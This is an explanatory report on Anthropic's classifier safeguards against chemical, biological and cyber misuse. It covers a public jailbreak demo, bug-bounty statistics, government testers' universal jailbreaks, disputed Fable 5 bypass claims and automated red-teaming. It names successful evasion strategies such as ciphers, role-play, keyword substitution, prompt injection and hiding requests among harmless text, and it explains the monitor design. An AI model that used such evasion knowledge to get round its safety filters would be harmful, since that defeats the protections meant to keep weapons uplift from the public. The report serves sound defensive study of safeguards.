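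From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by chemical-weapons classifiers. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions. Anthropic counted 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours in total on more than 300,000 chats. The same number of people passed the first question, so the count seems to leave out anyone who failed it.

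Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. One of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic called another case borderline because the participant had to feed the model parts of the last answer and substantially rework the attack for some other questions. The other two entrants used methods that did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic announced cash prizes only on the third day, so entrants had no announced prize for part of the time the defence held.

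Anthropic listed ciphers, role-play, keyword substitution and prompt injection (inserting instructions that the model's designers did not intend it to follow) among the most successful strategies. The list did not include benign paraphrasing or length exploitation. Keyword substitution resembles benign paraphrasing, but the model can connect the harmless word to what it stands for and so answer the real question.

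At least some people in the demo got past the classifiers themselves. The earlier finding that the best attacks mainly exploited the grading applies to one prototype and one grader, not to the method in general. Anthropic had changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell which made the difference. The demo's classifiers were presumably closer to the practical version than to the very strict prototype, which would have left more room for disguised requests. The earlier grader had counted topics, while in the demo Claude compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards and decided whether they shared enough detail. Participants got its verdict immediately and could keep adjusting their attacks, whereas the bounty had allowed one retry per report.

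Anthropic pointed out that a real attacker would have to test an answer by following it. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate suspicious accounts and update the filters. The grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% on one question, but Anthropic estimated that rerunning it would have changed only 0.26% of all outcomes. That check mainly caught good answers that the grader had failed to credit, so it gives little evidence of how often useless answers passed.

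### The exchange classifier

Ciphers and substitutions worked partly because the output classifier did not have access to the prompt. In further tests of this older design, Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get through by scattering a request among harmless material or by disguising the answer. Their solution was the exchange classifier, which checks the prompt before the model starts to answer, then checks the answer in small batches as the model writes, using the whole conversation as context. The team used its existing input classifier for this without special training. The change raised the cost of the filters by 50%, because a model the size of Haiku now had to process the answers, which a smaller model had done before.

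To reduce computation, the team split the work into two stages. A classifier about a third of the size screens every exchange and sends roughly 10% of traffic to the larger one. Because the small classifier never blocks an exchange itself, it can flag many harmless ones without annoying users.

The production system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the guarded model's internal activations. The model calculates these numbers anyway while it writes, so the probe costs almost nothing. It escalates about 5.5% of traffic, and the system then combines its score with that of the external classifier:

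$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Combining the probe with the Haiku-sized classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. In a test on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the two together let fewer attacks through than either did alone.

Training the probe posed a problem that also arises for the older output classifier. The label describes the whole exchange, but a harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences. An ordinary loss penalises the probe for scoring those sentences as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave the loss at each token $t$ the weight

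$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar{z}_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau)}$$

$\bar{z}_t$ is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weighting favours the highest scores. Tokens with low scores get little weight, so the probe can treat a harmless opening as harmless. A confident false alarm in a harmless answer gets a large weight and a large penalty. This weighting suits a filter that ends the answer at the first alarm.

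The production system uses about 3.5% as much computation as the older pair. Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the computation needed for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

### What the red-teamers found

Cunningham and colleagues tested all four designs with human red-teamers, who tried to get answers to eight CBRN questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers that met the half-detail threshold on more than five of the eight questions. The intervals in this table are calculated by treating each vulnerability as an independent event.

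| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per thousand queries (95% interval) | Attacks answering all eight | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 (0.010–0.032) | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 (0.001–0.032) | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 (0.003–0.021) | none at detail similar to an unguarded model | 0.036% |
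| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 (0.0001–0.028) | 0 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The lack of a universal jailbreak in the bounty therefore reflects who took part and what tools they had.

The low refusal rate is an achievement, but the size of the improvement depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system, based on the 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals measured in 2025. The team's newer build of the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, and the drop from that build is about a third. The exchange classifier and the two-stage system both refused less traffic than the production system did.

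The vulnerability rate looks like a steady improvement, but the last step rests on a single event. The intervals for the older pair and the production system overlap heavily. Overlap does not rule out a difference, so it is worth comparing the two systems directly. Together they had 14 vulnerabilities, and the production system received about 22% of their combined queries. If both had been equally easy to break, the chance of finding at most one of the 14 in the production system would have been

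$$0.778^{14} + 14 \times 0.222 \times 0.778^{13} \approx 0.15$$

A result at least this favourable would therefore occur by chance about one time in seven. The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and by the same calculation a result at least that favourable would occur by chance about 4.5% of the time. There is thus moderately good evidence that judging prompt and answer together helps, but very weak evidence that the production version is safer than the other two.

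Even these figures are approximate, because the events may not be independent and some queries take more effort than others. A participant who finds one weakness can submit several attacks based on it. The production system received its 198,000 queries in an estimated 1,736 hours, or about 114 an hour, which suggests that participants automated some of them.

Cunningham and colleagues also report that the one successful attack on the production system took 30 hours to find, longer than the quickest success against any other design. But the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually take less time than a single discovery, even if the systems are equally hard to break. The average discovery time for the two-stage system was 33 hours, and the one attack on the exchange classifier that got answers to all eight questions took 100 hours to find.

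For the two-stage and production systems, the team replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old four, with their rubrics, for practice. The maximum reward rose to $35,000. Each "strong pass", an answer with at least 75% of the detail in the answer from a model without safeguards, increased the payment by 5%. The original bounty had paid nothing for such extra detail.

The team also paid more for universal attacks and less for those that answered fewer questions. This gave participants who could answer only six questions less reason to submit a report, although six answers were enough for a high-risk vulnerability. The practice rubrics may have had the opposite effect by showing participants what kind of content scored well. The guarded model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. The researchers think this change had little effect on the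 comparison between the older pair and the exchange classifier, because the classifiers provide most of the robustness.

### Government testers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had been testing the classifiers since before their deployment. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic reported that the two government bodies had found several universal jailbreaks in versions of the system, including versions that guarded Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic restructured the safeguards in response to one of them, because patching that attack alone would have left the underlying weakness in place. The testers had also built an automated system that turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one.

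These teams had far more help than an ordinary attacker would. Anthropic gave them unguarded models to practise on, its criteria for harmful answers, details of the defence's design and the classifiers' scores in real time. Their success shows that skilled people with good information could beat the classifiers, but not that a novice could. A bounty with a few hundred participants can easily miss this kind of weakness.

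The pattern seems to have continued. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 risk assessment, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that UK AISI was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. He doubted that even AISI was close to the limit of what attackers could find.

### Fable 5 and cybersecurity

Much of the public argument about Claude's filters in 2026 concerned cybersecurity, which the classifiers in the bounty did not cover. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers for both cybersecurity and biology. A jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator soon claimed to have bypassed its safeguards. *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (VPNCentral, 2026) describes the outputs as related to cybersecurity and chemistry. Anthropic replied that the examples did not prove a real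 jailbreak of its core safety systems. The security expert Bruce Schneier disagreed and wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that users had needed only days to get around the restriction on cyberattacks.

Amazon researchers reported that they had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, after learning of the report, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

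In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that the report revealed no dangerous new ability. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in ordinary programming. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for it and said that CAISI considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The 99% figure covers one known technique, so it cannot be compared with the success rates in the earlier tests.

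Part of the disagreement is about what should count as a serious jailbreak. Anthropic proposed a severity scale whose first criterion is how much an attack lets someone do beyond what their existing tools allow. An attack that adds nothing gets the lowest rating, regardless of anything else. The score also falls if an expert has to pick out the outputs that work. The bounty's rubric had neither rule, since it compared an answer only with what an unguarded model would write. Amazon's finding would probably rate very low on the new scale. However, the scale is a draft for cybersecurity alone, and Anthropic proposed it after its newest model had been off the market for almost three weeks because of a jailbreak report.

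### The weapons classifiers in 2026

The biology filters on Fable 5 are more closely related to the classifiers in the bounty. At launch they blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. In August, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to allow more harmless uses and retrained the classifier, which reduced these transfers by about 85%. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the new version still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research, but gives no jailbreak success rate from before or after the change.

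That month's risk assessment also revealed that the biological-weapons classifiers had not run on some contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The traffic carried a label for internal use, and according to Mowshowitz about 50,000 people had this access. He thinks there is a good chance that anyone who gets around the classifiers will do so through a gap like this rather than with a jailbreak. The original bounty had exposed a smaller deployment mistake, which let text through after the filter had flagged it.

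In an October update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic compared bug bounties with automated red-teaming. The company had run bounties against its biological-weapons classifiers from April to September 2026, then ran an automated red-teaming system on the same eight questions and three generations of production classifiers. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and tied it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

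The update gives no scores, so the automated attacks may have produced complete answers or just better partial ones. Winning on each question separately is also not a universal jailbreak. If Anthropic graded the answers with a rubric like the earlier ones, an automated system could have gained some of its lead by learning what the grader rewards. Still, the result makes it hard to treat a few months of human attempts as a good estimate of what a determined attacker could find.

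In the same roadmap, Anthropic commits to keeping its weapons safeguards at least as rigorous as they were in February 2026, but it does not promise a specific level of effectiveness because attackers keep adapting.
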